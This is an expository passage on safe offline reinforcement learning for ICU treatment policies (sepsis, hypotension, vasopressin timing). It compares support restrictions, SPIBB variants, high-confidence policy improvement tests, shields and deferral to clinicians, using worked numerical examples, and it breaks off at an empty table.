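The tests used 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, and the policies chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour window. The four versions of the method differ only in which limits they include, except that the versions with floors also need a different optimiser. "Escalation" is the share of windows below either floor in which the policy increased treatment. "Dose change" is the average change in vasopressor dose from one window to the next.

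| Limits | Agreement with clinicians | Escalation | Dose change | Simulated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | 2.5% | 48.1 | no estimate |
| Floors only | about 0% | 49.6% | 50.5 | no estimate |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 36.9% | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| Both | 54.9% | 44.8% | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | – | 4.3 | 6.3% |

With the floors alone, the policy almost never agreed with clinicians, and its doses jumped roughly 12 times as much as theirs. Its simulated patients became too unstable for a mortality estimate. These results are the best evidence here for restrictions based on support. A limit on harm depends on a model's prediction of harm, and that prediction is unreliable for treatments unlike those in the data.

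The guardian also accounted for most of the reduction in low urine output. Compared with clinicians' care, the guardian alone reduced the share of states below the urine floor by 19.0%, and the guardian and floors together reduced it by 19.6%. Adding the floors made a larger difference to simulated mortality, which fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. States below the oxygen floor fell by 49.8% with both parts but rose by 90.7% in the version with no limits.

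Staying near the data was not enough by itself, though. Yan and colleagues also added the guardian to conservative Q-learning, a standard method that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. The combined method agreed with clinicians 91% of the time and improved oxygen more than any other method, with 59.4% fewer states below the oxygen floor. But it put more states below the urine floor than clinicians did. Yan and colleagues suggest that oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on delayed effects that the method doesn't model.

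All the mortality figures come from a simulator, so the reported 78% reduction in deaths should not be taken literally. The simulator predicts a patient's next state from similar past patients, and the four versions in the table also trained on a model of this kind. Such a model can draw only on outcomes that past patients had, so it is badly suited to revealing the harm of a treatment course that nobody received. The escalation measure is also flawed because it counts any increase in treatment as appropriate. More fluid could be the wrong response to low oxygen in a patient whose lungs are already full of fluid.

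Clinical floors also catch only the harms that someone thought to list, and only while the patient is under observation. A urine floor might have given some warning about starch, since more of the patients who received it needed an artificial kidney. But 6S counted deaths over 90 days, and these simulated stays last about three days. The support restriction can exclude a dangerous treatment that no designer listed, provided that doctors already avoid it. The two kinds of limit miss different harms, which is a good reason to use both.

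*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested guarded conservative Q-learning on simulated patients with acute hypotension. Patients with similar measurements can respond differently to the same treatment, so the researchers fitted a separate simulator to each patient. Across ten test patients, a policy trained on pooled data kept mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above for 65% of the time, compared with 86% for policies trained on the test patient's own simulator. Results varied widely between patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Average pressure under the pooled policy was 77.6 mmHg, within the target range of 65 to 80, even though patients spent about a third of the time below that range. High pressures at some times or in some patients offset the low ones, so a safety limit on average pressure would not have detected the periods of low pressure.

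## How the rule differs from a guarantee of improvement

A hospital that is considering a learned policy will want to know whether its patients would do at least as well as they do now. Research on *safe policy improvement* tries to answer this with a proof. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the standard form of the guarantee:

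$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\rho$ is a policy's value from the start of a trajectory. The *baseline* $\pi_b$ is the policy to match, usually the behaviour policy. The *margin* $\zeta$ is the largest loss the guarantee tolerates, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. If the reward is survival, $\zeta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learned policy loses at most two more patients in every hundred than the clinicians do, with a 5% chance that this is wrong.

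The support restriction uses the behaviour policy to decide which actions to permit, but it doesn't compare that policy's value with the learned policy's. It also doesn't limit how much worse the learned policy can be. The threshold $\tau$ isn't an error rate, so setting it to 3% doesn't mean the learned policy has a 3% chance of doing worse than the clinicians.

### How a permitted policy can be worse than current practice

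Suppose clinicians give a certain kind of patient treatment A 98% of the time and treatment B 2% of the time. A is worth 0.5 on average and B is worth 1.0, so the clinicians' average is

$$0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 1.0 = 0.51.$$

A 3% threshold forbids B. The only policy left gives A to everyone, and it is worth 0.50.

The loss occurs because the clinicians' own policy breaks the rule, so the learner must choose from a set of policies that excludes the one it is supposed to match. This can happen even if the learner's estimates are perfect, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

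A guarantee with a margin of 0.01 would allow a loss as small as 0.01, but over many decisions the loss can be far larger. Suppose patients survive only if they get B at some point in a 71-hour stay, and clinicians start it in 2% of hours. About 76% of patients then get B ($1 - 0.98^{71}$). Because the rule forbids B in every hour, no patients would survive under it.

If every treatment that clinicians give meets the threshold, the clinicians' policy is in the permitted set, and a learner with exact values would do at least as well as they do. Errors in estimated values might still lead the learner to do worse, as in the earlier example where 19 inferior treatments each had 100 patients and passed the threshold.

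### Testing a candidate on held-out patients

One route to a guarantee is to treat the learned policy as a candidate that has to pass a test. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) do this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user chooses the lowest acceptable value, such as the clinicians' average, and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. It searches one fifth of the trajectories for a single promising policy.
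2. It uses importance weights on the other four fifths to compute a lower confidence limit on that policy's value.
3. It returns the policy if the limit reaches the user's minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the hospital carries on as before.

The algorithm tests only one policy because each extra test is another chance of error. If it tested two on the same data and returned whichever passed, the error rate could be as high as $2\delta$.

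The candidate can come from any batch method, so a designer could train a policy under the support restriction and then test it this way. The policy that gives A to everyone has a lower value than the clinicians' 0.51, so with $\delta = 0.05$ it would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

The test is also less likely to overrate a policy than the estimates in the two hypotension papers. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, so a patient with zero weight counts as a return of 0. In the earlier sepsis example, this kind of average gave the never-treat policy 76%, below the clinicians' 86%, so the policy would fail the test.

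Good policies often fail the test too. Suppose that 86% of patients survive under the clinicians, and 90% would survive if everyone got a treatment that clinicians gave to 3% of them. Of 10,000 patients on record, the test uses 8,000. Weights of about 33 (1/0.03) give the estimate a standard error of about 6 points, so a typical 95% lower limit is about 80%. That is below 86%, so the test rejects the better policy. The policy would need about 49,000 test patients to pass half the time. A rarer treatment would need more, so restricting policies to actions the data support makes the test easier to pass.

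Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the limit. The most rigorous uses a concentration inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. This method is very conservative, and its 95% limit was never too high in 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size. A t-test and a form of bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) give tighter limits, but their error rates can exceed $\delta$. All three methods require the behaviour probabilities and assume that future patients will resemble past ones.

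The larger difficulty is the long horizon, as it was for the value estimates in the hypotension studies. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that methods based on importance weights need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

The second route builds the baseline into the learned policy. Laroche and colleagues call their method *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). The designer sets a count threshold $N_\wedge$. If the record has fewer than $N_\wedge$ cases of an action in a state, the learned policy gives that action exactly the clinicians' probability. All the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value:

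$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(a \mid s) & \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge, \\ \sum_{a' :\, N(s,a') \ge N_\wedge} \pi_b(a' \mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best well-recorded action}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For treatments A and B, the result depends on how many patients are on record. The table is based on the assumption that the learner ranks B above A once it has enough cases.

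| Similar patients | Cases of B | Support restriction, τ = 3% | SPIBB, N∧ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | A for everyone, worth 0.50 | A 98%, B 2%, worth 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 100 | A for everyone, worth 0.50 | B for everyone, worth 1.00 |

SPIBB reproduces current practice when there is little data and finds the better treatment when there is more. Even then, the support restriction excludes that treatment because clinicians give it only 2% of the time.

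The two methods also treat borderline actions differently. In the earlier example, clinicians gave treatments A to E with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. A record of 400 similar patients would then contain 12 cases of D and eight of E. SPIBB gives D to 3% of patients, E to 2%, and the best of A, B and C to the other 95%. A 3% support threshold would forbid E but allow a policy that gave D to everyone.

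The same idea carries over to the Bellman target, which becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a' \text{ thin}} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a') + \gamma\Big(\sum_{a' \text{ well recorded}} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\Big) \max_{a' \text{ well recorded}} Q(s',a').$$

Actions with few records still contribute to the target, but only in proportion to how often clinicians choose them. If the estimated value of a treatment is 0.5 too high and clinicians give it 2% of the time, the target is too high by about 0.01. In ordinary Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate, nearly the whole error could enter the target.

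Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of an action with few records but never raise it. In their experiments, it was safer than the original and did better in most cases, but the proof doesn't cover it. In the example, if B's ten recorded patients happened to do badly, the variant would drop B and end up at 0.50, just like the support restriction.

*Soft-SPIBB* replaces the sharp cut-off with a budget for change. As Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) describe it in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, the learned policy must satisfy

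$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

in every state, where $e(s,a)$ is an error bound that shrinks as cases accumulate. Take $e = 1/\sqrt{N}$ for illustration and the record of 500 patients. The errors are 0.045 for A and 0.316 for B, so moving a share $x$ of patients from A to B uses up $0.361x$ of the budget. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the policy could raise B from 2% to about 30%. The proven bound is looser than SPIBB's, but the method found better policies in tests.

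A designer could also mix the learned policy with the clinicians' policy. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a high-probability bound for such a mixture, measured against the estimated behaviour policy. The bound's error term grows with the ratio of the learned policy's probabilities to the estimated ones, which a support threshold would cap at $1/\tau$. Mixing doesn't fully fix the rule, because a half-and-half mixture of the clinicians' policy and giving everyone A is worth 0.505, still below 0.51.

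### How many cases the proof requires

The guarantee is expensive. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result, which says that a learner can safely optimise without any restriction if every action in every state has at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

cases. Consider a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum value of 1, and ask for a margin of 0.1 with $\delta = 0.05$. The fraction is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each of the 100 state–action pairs needs about 2.05 million cases. The whole record would need at least 205 million steps.

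SPIBB lets some pairs fall short of $N_\wedge$, because the policy copies the baseline there. Its own theorem gives the margin as

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(\pi_b)\big),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is a value in the model fitted to the record. The bracket is the estimated gain over the baseline. If the estimated gain is zero, a margin of 0.1 requires $N_\wedge \approx 8.2$ million. With an estimated gain of 0.1, the requirement falls to about 2.05 million.

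Medical problems are larger. For the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 dose combinations, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other settings unchanged, the first formula requires about 4.3 billion cases of each dose combination in each state.

Researchers use far smaller values of $N_\wedge$. Laroche and colleagues set it to 5 and 20 in a test problem with 25 states and 4 actions, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 as the best compromise. With the settings above and $N_\wedge = 20$, the first term of the margin is about 64. Rewards in this problem are never negative, so values lie between 0 and 1. No policy can lose more than 1, so a margin this large guarantees nothing.

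Small thresholds nevertheless worked well in simulation. In the 25-state problem, a learner crosses a five-by-five grid and moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets of each size and averaged the worst 1% of results. This average was at or above the baseline, except for slight losses when $N_\wedge$ was low and the dataset held only ten trajectories. This is good evidence that the bound is very pessimistic for problems like this one, but it doesn't establish a safe value of $N_\wedge$ for a hospital, where nobody can run so many trials.

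A newer bound, quoted in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025), lowers the requirement because its logarithm no longer contains $2^{|S|}$. It gives about 4.6 million cases for the small problem, instead of 8.2 million. (This figure uses $\zeta^2$, since the $\zeta$ in the printed formula is almost certainly an error.) The saving is greater in large problems. With 750 states and 25 actions, the logarithm falls from 533 to 25.

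Their own contribution is to pool data. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so each slip gives information about all of them. If a designer knows which state–action pairs have the same transition probabilities, the algorithm can add up their counts before comparing them with $N_\wedge$. Before looking at any data, it also computes the best and worst values each action could have under any possible probabilities, and removes actions that can't be part of an optimal policy.

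Engelen and colleagues report that these techniques together improve data efficiency by "multiple orders of magnitude" with the same guarantee. But even if all 100 pairs in the small problem shared one set of probabilities, the proof would still require an average of about 46,000 cases per pair with pooling alone. Pooling relies on knowledge that is common in robotics but rare in medicine, where no one knows that two kinds of patient respond to a drug in exactly the same way.

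### When researchers must estimate the baseline

SPIBB copies the clinicians' probabilities, which hospitals don't record. Simão and colleagues show that a guarantee survives if the algorithm uses observed frequencies instead. The error rate rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + 2\delta'$, and the margin grows by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories and $\delta'$ is the allowance for error in the estimated baseline. The proof splits the comparison in two. One part is the learned policy against the estimated baseline, which SPIBB's theorem covers. The other is the estimated baseline against the true one, which depends on how well the record represents what clinicians do.

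In the small problem, with $R_{\max} = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 0.025$, about 63,000 trajectories are enough to keep the extra margin to 0.1, and confidence falls from 95% to 90%. This data requirement is modest compared with the millions of cases that SPIBB already requires. In experiments on random problems and a navigation task, Simão and colleagues found that estimating the baseline caused little loss of performance.

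Other researchers got worse results with an estimated baseline. In the two-step problem described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that SPIBB often missed the best policy because of rarely visited states. If a state occurs once in the record, the estimated baseline gives 100% probability to whatever the clinician did that time, and SPIBB copies it. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) also found that SPIBB's worst results deteriorated in a grid problem when they replaced the true baseline with an estimate. Their simulated expert acted optimally except in a few states, where it usually chose the worst action.

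Hidden confounding is a more serious problem, because a policy can copy how often doctors treat without copying which patients they treat. In the earlier bolus example, doctors treated 60 of 100 patients who looked alike on record, but none of the 20 with fluid in their lungs, and 84 survived. A policy that copied the overall rate would give a bolus to a random 60% of all 100. Only about 79 would survive, about five fewer than under the doctors, even though the policy would match the recorded baseline exactly. The proofs depend on the recorded state containing everything that matters, so they can't rule out this kind of loss.

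### When a support filter does carry a guarantee

A filter based on support can guarantee improvement if it leaves the clinicians' policy in the permitted set. Liu and colleagues prove this for their joint-frequency filter when there are finitely many states and actions. They require $b \le \mu_{\min}$, where $b$ is the cut-off and $\mu_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest state–action pair, so the filter removes nothing that clinicians did. For treatments A and B, a cut-off of 2% satisfies this condition, but 3% doesn't.

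The guarantee weakens gradually if the cut-off is a little too high. Their main theorem adds $V_{\max}\epsilon_\zeta/(1-\gamma)$ to the possible loss, where $\epsilon_\zeta$ is the chance that the comparison policy takes a filtered action. In this one-step example, clinicians give B 2% of the time, so the extra term is 0.02, which exceeds the actual loss of 0.01. A designer could estimate $\epsilon_\zeta$ for a hospital by counting how often clinicians' decisions fall outside the permitted set. If they often do, the restriction may exclude too much of current practice for the learned policy to perform as well.

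In numbers, the guarantee is even weaker than SPIBB's. Without constants and logarithms, the main term of the allowed loss is

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{b(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{n}}.$$

In the small problem, $b$ can be at most 0.01, and a loss of 0.1 would require about $10^{14}$ recorded steps. Liu and colleagues point out that they designed their method for much larger problems, where SPIBB's proof doesn't apply.

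### Protecting several outcomes in sepsis

A policy can improve survival but do worse on another objective. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the learned policy to do at least as well as the clinicians on every objective. The user sets a weight for each objective. In each state, the algorithm maximises the weighted sum of estimated values while keeping the policy within the Soft-SPIBB budget and its estimated advantage over the clinicians non-negative for every objective.

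The test used records of 20,954 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 750 states and 25 dose combinations. The first objective was survival, with a reward of 100 for a patient who lived and −100 for one who died. The second was a penalty of 10 each time the policy chose a treatment with fewer than ten cases in that state. This turns the support restriction into an objective that the user can weigh against survival. The table gives one of the two reported value estimates; the other is similar.

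| Weights (survival, rarity) | Method | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1, 0 | No baseline condition | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1, 0 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | No baseline condition | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | No baseline condition | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 76.1 | 0.07 |

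In the last two rows, the policy whose only aim was to avoid rare treatments almost never used one, but its estimated survival score was below the clinicians'. The policy with the baseline condition avoided rare treatments nearly as completely and scored above the clinicians. Avoiding rare treatments therefore wasn't enough to preserve the estimated survival score, as in the example of 0.51 against 0.50.

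The condition also made policies less aggressive. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians' most common choice was to withhold vasopressors. A policy trained only for survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those states, more than half the time in large doses. Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93 of those states.

Satija and colleagues also tried deleting rare treatments from the training data. With a cut-off of 100 cases, the standard learner's survival score fell to 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the clinicians. Deleting records is harsher than forbidding actions because it also removes the data on what happened afterwards, so this result probably overstates how much the support restriction would lower the score.

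None of these scores can be taken literally, since a survival score of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of sepsis patients lived. The formal guarantee is also weak. It allows a loss of $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on each objective, which is 100 points when $\epsilon = 0.01$, the smallest value in the simulated tests. A policy could satisfy the guarantee even if the survival score fell from 65 to −35.

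### Recommending a change only at decision points

Copying a baseline is awkward in a hospital, because no one wants a computer to pick treatments at random in the proportions doctors use. The system could instead make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) reduced the treatment options to four: nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or fluids with vasopressors. An option counted as valid for a patient if clinicians had given it in at least 20 closely similar recorded states. They called states with two or more valid options *decision points* and grouped these into 33 clusters, few enough for a doctor to check one by one.

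The three learned policies had effective sample sizes of about 1,900 on 3,914 test stays, or roughly half. This is far higher than in most of the studies described so far, although the researchers capped the largest weights, which tends to raise the figure. The policies' estimated values were −0.93 to −0.94, against −1.11 for clinicians. The method has no proof of improvement, and its count rule is another way of restricting the policy to actions the data support.

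Sharma and colleagues added a second condition and a proof. Their method allows an action only if it has at least $N_\wedge$ cases in that state and its estimated value is at least the clinicians' average there. If no action qualifies, the system defers to the clinicians. In the example with 500 patients and $N_\wedge = 20$, B has too few cases and A's value is below the clinicians' average of 0.51, so the system defers and the value for patients stays at 0.51.

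Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) \ge -\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{C(N_\wedge)}{\delta}},$$

where $C(N_\wedge)$ is the number of state–action pairs with at least $N_\wedge$ cases. The bound doesn't need the clinicians' probabilities, and states that nobody visits don't affect it. In the small problem it requires about 76,000 cases per recommended action even if all 100 pairs qualify, roughly a hundredth of SPIBB's 8.2 million. At $N_\wedge = 50$, the setting they used on hospital data, the allowed loss would still be 3.9, when the largest possible loss is 1.

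The method also handles a case where the joint-frequency filter fails. Suppose 200 patients got the same treatment, passed through 100 different states, two patients in each, and recovered. The filter assigns zero value to these rare states, so the treatment looks worthless. The decision-point method averages the 200 outcomes directly, so its estimate reflects the treatment's success.

On the hypotension data, the method deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only one of four methods, including SPIBB and the filter of Liu and colleagues, whose estimated value exceeded the clinicians'. Over a 71-hour stay, the remaining 5% amounts to three or four recommendations, which a doctor could realistically review. Having so few departures also keeps the importance weights manageable. But the version for continuous patient data looks only one decision ahead, so it can't find improvements that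 depend on a planned sequence of actions.

Deferral makes use of the doctor's private knowledge only when the system makes no recommendation. In the bolus example, 60 patients received a bolus and 90% of them survived, compared with 84% overall. A bolus therefore meets both conditions at $N_\wedge = 50$, so the system would recommend it even for patients with fluid in their lungs.

### Adding a shield

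All these guarantees are relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous, a policy can meet them and be just as dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines SPIBB with a *shield*, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead to a state the designer has marked as unsafe.

The algorithm computes the shield from the logged data. It first puts an interval around each transition probability, wide enough that, with high confidence, every interval contains the true value. It then finds the worst-case probability that an action leads to an unsafe state before the goal, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. If this risk reaches a limit $\theta$, the shield forbids the action, however common it is in the data. A discredited treatment like starch could therefore fail the shield even though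 it would pass any support threshold, provided that the data contained evidence of the harm.

Rare actions also tend to fail because their intervals are wide. Suppose a treatment's only danger is immediate and none of its ten recorded patients came to harm. A 95% interval of the kind the shield uses extends about 43 percentage points above the estimate, so at $\theta = 0.2$ the shield forbids the treatment. The treatment would need about 47 harmless cases to be permitted, and more when the intervals have to hold for every transition at once.

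The shield also applies to the baseline, so SPIBB guarantees approximate improvement only over the *shielded* baseline, which may be worse than what clinicians do now. If the shield blocked B for lack of data, the shielded baseline would assign A to everyone, and the policy's value could again be 0.50.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, the largest a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. They estimated the baseline from data, set $N_\wedge$ to 3 or 7 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. On small datasets, shielded methods generally did better than unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, shielded methods did better in their worst 1% of runs than unshielded methods did on average. The difference mostly disappeared with plenty of data.

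The method needs a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible, and the designer of a medical system would have neither in full. The shield also does not count risk that a patient has already faced. An action with a 5% immediate risk and no later danger passes a 20% limit every time, but repeating it ten times exposes the patient to a total risk of about 40%.

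## What is lost when rare actions are prohibited

Forbidding a treatment does harm whenever it was the right one for some patients. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, notes that removing rare actions reduces the risk of unsafe recommendations but may also discard valuable treatments. The cost of the support restriction is the gap between the best policy and the best policy that the rule allows:

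$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_\tau} V^{\pi}.$$

For a single decision, the loss is the value of the best treatment minus the value of the best permitted one, averaged over patients. This difference is zero for any kind of patient whose best treatment meets the threshold.

Prohibiting a rare action can lose much more value than a comparison with current practice shows. In the earlier example with treatments A (worth 0.5) and B (worth 1.0), forbidding B lowers the best achievable value by 0.50, but patients end up only 0.01 worse off than under the clinicians. Nobody would notice that the other 0.49 was missing, because patients never had that improvement.

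### What the record can say about the cost

If nobody ever tried a treatment, the record would look the same whether it saves every patient or none. Suppose the best permitted treatment has a survival rate of 80%. Forbidding the untried one then lowers the best achievable survival rate by between 0 and 20 percentage points, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, turn this ignorance into a theorem about problems with one decision. They consider a learner that picks the policy with the highest importance-weighted estimate. Even with unlimited data, its choice can fall short of the best policy by

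$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \times \max_{\pi} D(\pi \mid \pi_b),$$

where $D$, the *support divergence*, is the share of a policy's decisions that go to actions with zero probability in the record. Their proof constructs a case in which every recorded action earns the lowest reward and every unrecorded one the highest.

The record gives some information about a treatment that is rare but not absent. Suppose the permitted alternative has a survival rate of 80%. If 9 of 10 recorded patients survived with the rare treatment, the 95% interval for its survival rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so forbidding it could lower survival by anywhere from 0 to 20 points. If 180 of 200 survived, the interval is 85% to 94%, and the loss is 5 to 14 points. A 3% threshold would forbid this treatment if the 200 cases came from 10,000 similar patients. A designer should therefore examine the outcomes of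 rare treatments with this many recorded cases before forbidding them. The calculation is valid only if the doctors' reasons for choosing the treatment are on record, which is often doubtful when they chose it for so few patients.

### Five reasons for rarity

Two treatments can both have a frequency of 2% for entirely different reasons, and the cost of forbidding them differs accordingly.

If doctors avoid a treatment because it is dangerous, as they did with starch after the trials, nothing is lost by forbidding it. The safety argument is meant for cases like this.

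A treatment can also be rare because few patients need it. Futoma and colleagues attribute the lack of standard treatment for low blood pressure largely to its many possible causes. Some of these causes are much less common than others. Forbidding the treatment for a rare cause has little effect on average survival but may be fatal for the few patients whose low blood pressure has that cause.

Large fluid doses in sepsis are a documented example. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a discrete BCQ policy trained on the records of 19,287 patients almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid in a four-hour window. Doctors typically give such doses to critically ill patients, for whom guidelines recommend up to 2 litres or more. The policy used a strict limit, permitting a treatment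 only if clinicians chose it at least half as often as the most common one. Tang and colleagues also suspect that the algorithm could not easily estimate the effects of large doses because the patients who received them were few and unusually varied.

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood, is an even clearer case. Doctors reserve it for the most critically ill children. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an international registry recorded only 2,394 runs in children in 2021. In a record of all children in intensive care, starting ECMO would probably be too rare to meet most support thresholds.

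New treatments are rare in the data because most of the record predates them. Suppose a drug is introduced in the last year of a ten-year record, and doctors give it to 20% of that year's patients. Its overall frequency is 2%, so a 3% threshold excludes it. Using only the last year's data would allow the drug but discard nine tenths of the record.

When treatments are scarce or expensive, the loss should be measured against the best policy that uses the same supply, because the best policy without that limit may give everyone a machine that the hospital doesn't have. If a hospital has machines for 2% of patients, a 3% threshold leaves them all idle. If it has machines for 4%, the threshold permits them but doesn't help allocate them, so the policy may recommend them for everyone.

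The loss can be largest when a treatment is rare because of habit, since it might help many patients rather than a few. Habits vary widely in the use of vasopressin, a second-line drug for septic shock. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, compared groups of patients who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug. In one Boston hospital, 49% of them also received vasopressin. In a dataset from 208 other hospitals, only 20% did, although these patients had the same median severity score when shock began and were on higher doses of norepinephrine. The datasets cover different years, so habit may not explain the whole difference.

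### A rescue treatment that looks unnecessary

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients whose records look alike, 200 need a rescue treatment that raises their survival from 40% to 80%. Doctors recognise 190 of them from something not recorded in the chart, and treat only those 190. The treatment's recorded frequency is therefore 1.9%, so a 3% minimum frequency would forbid it.

- Under current practice, $190 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.4 = 156$ of the 200 survive.
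- Under the rule, $200 \times 0.4 = 80$ survive, so 76 more patients die.

This loss would look like a gain in the logged data. Suppose the other 9,800 patients survive 90% of the time without the rescue treatment. Then 8,976 of all 10,000 patients survive under the clinicians, or 89.8%. Among the 9,810 patients who don't receive the treatment, the survival rate is 89.9%, which is the estimated value of never giving it. The true value is 89.0%. The treated patients' results wouldn't reveal the error either, because their survival rate is 80%, lower than that of the untreated patients.

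Removing the threshold wouldn't help, since a learner using these figures would reject the treatment anyway. The problem is that the state leaves out the sign doctors act on. If the chart included that sign, the 200 patients would form a separate state, in which doctors gave the treatment 95% of the time. The rule would then permit the treatment, and the learner would estimate survival at 80% with it and 40% without.

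### Vasopressin in septic shock

OVISS, the vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues whose missing infection data came up earlier, used data from 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule for starting the drug. It tested the rule on three other datasets with 10,217 patients. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, while clinicians gave it to 31%. The rule also started the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 µg/kg/min compared with the clinicians' 0.37.

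Starting the drug in any particular hour is rare, even though 31% of patients receive it. A quarter of the treated patients had started by the first hour after shock began, half by hour 5 and three quarters by hour 14. If nobody left the record in between, about 8% of all patients started in the first hour, then about 2% of those still untreated started each hour until hour 5, and about 1% each hour until hour 14. Half of the learned rule's starts came after hour 4. A 3% threshold would have forbidden starting the drug at that point for an average patient, though the probability of starting may well have been above 3% for sicker patients.

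The article does not describe a threshold of this kind, although its detailed methods are in a supplement. Kalimouttou and colleagues handled unusual decisions mainly by weighting and by repeating the analysis in narrower groups, such as patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it.

Few patients were treated exactly as the rule would have treated them. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, and 338 of these started in the recommended hour. If these figures describe the same 10,217 patients, another 509 neither received the drug nor had it recommended. Only about 8% of patients would then have been treated according to the rule throughout, and the rest would have zero weight from the point where their treatment first differed from it.

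The rule's estimated reward was higher than the clinicians', and in hours when treatment matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower. But the result was sensitive to modelling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds were only 9% lower, with an interval that included no effect. Models with two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward, gave no statistically significant result.

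Other clinicians were cautious. In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) argues that how sick patients were when they started vasopressin mattered for survival, not the exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, but those trials didn't test this rule.

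A support restriction might therefore have led to more deaths here, or it might have spared more than half of the patients a drug they didn't need. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

### Later records contain even less

Once a hospital adopts a learned policy, the decisions made under it become the next set of logged data. In the earlier example with treatments A to E, suppose the policy recommends C for everyone, and doctors follow it 90% of the time and otherwise choose treatments as they did before.

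| Treatment | First record | Next record | Next policy, τ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
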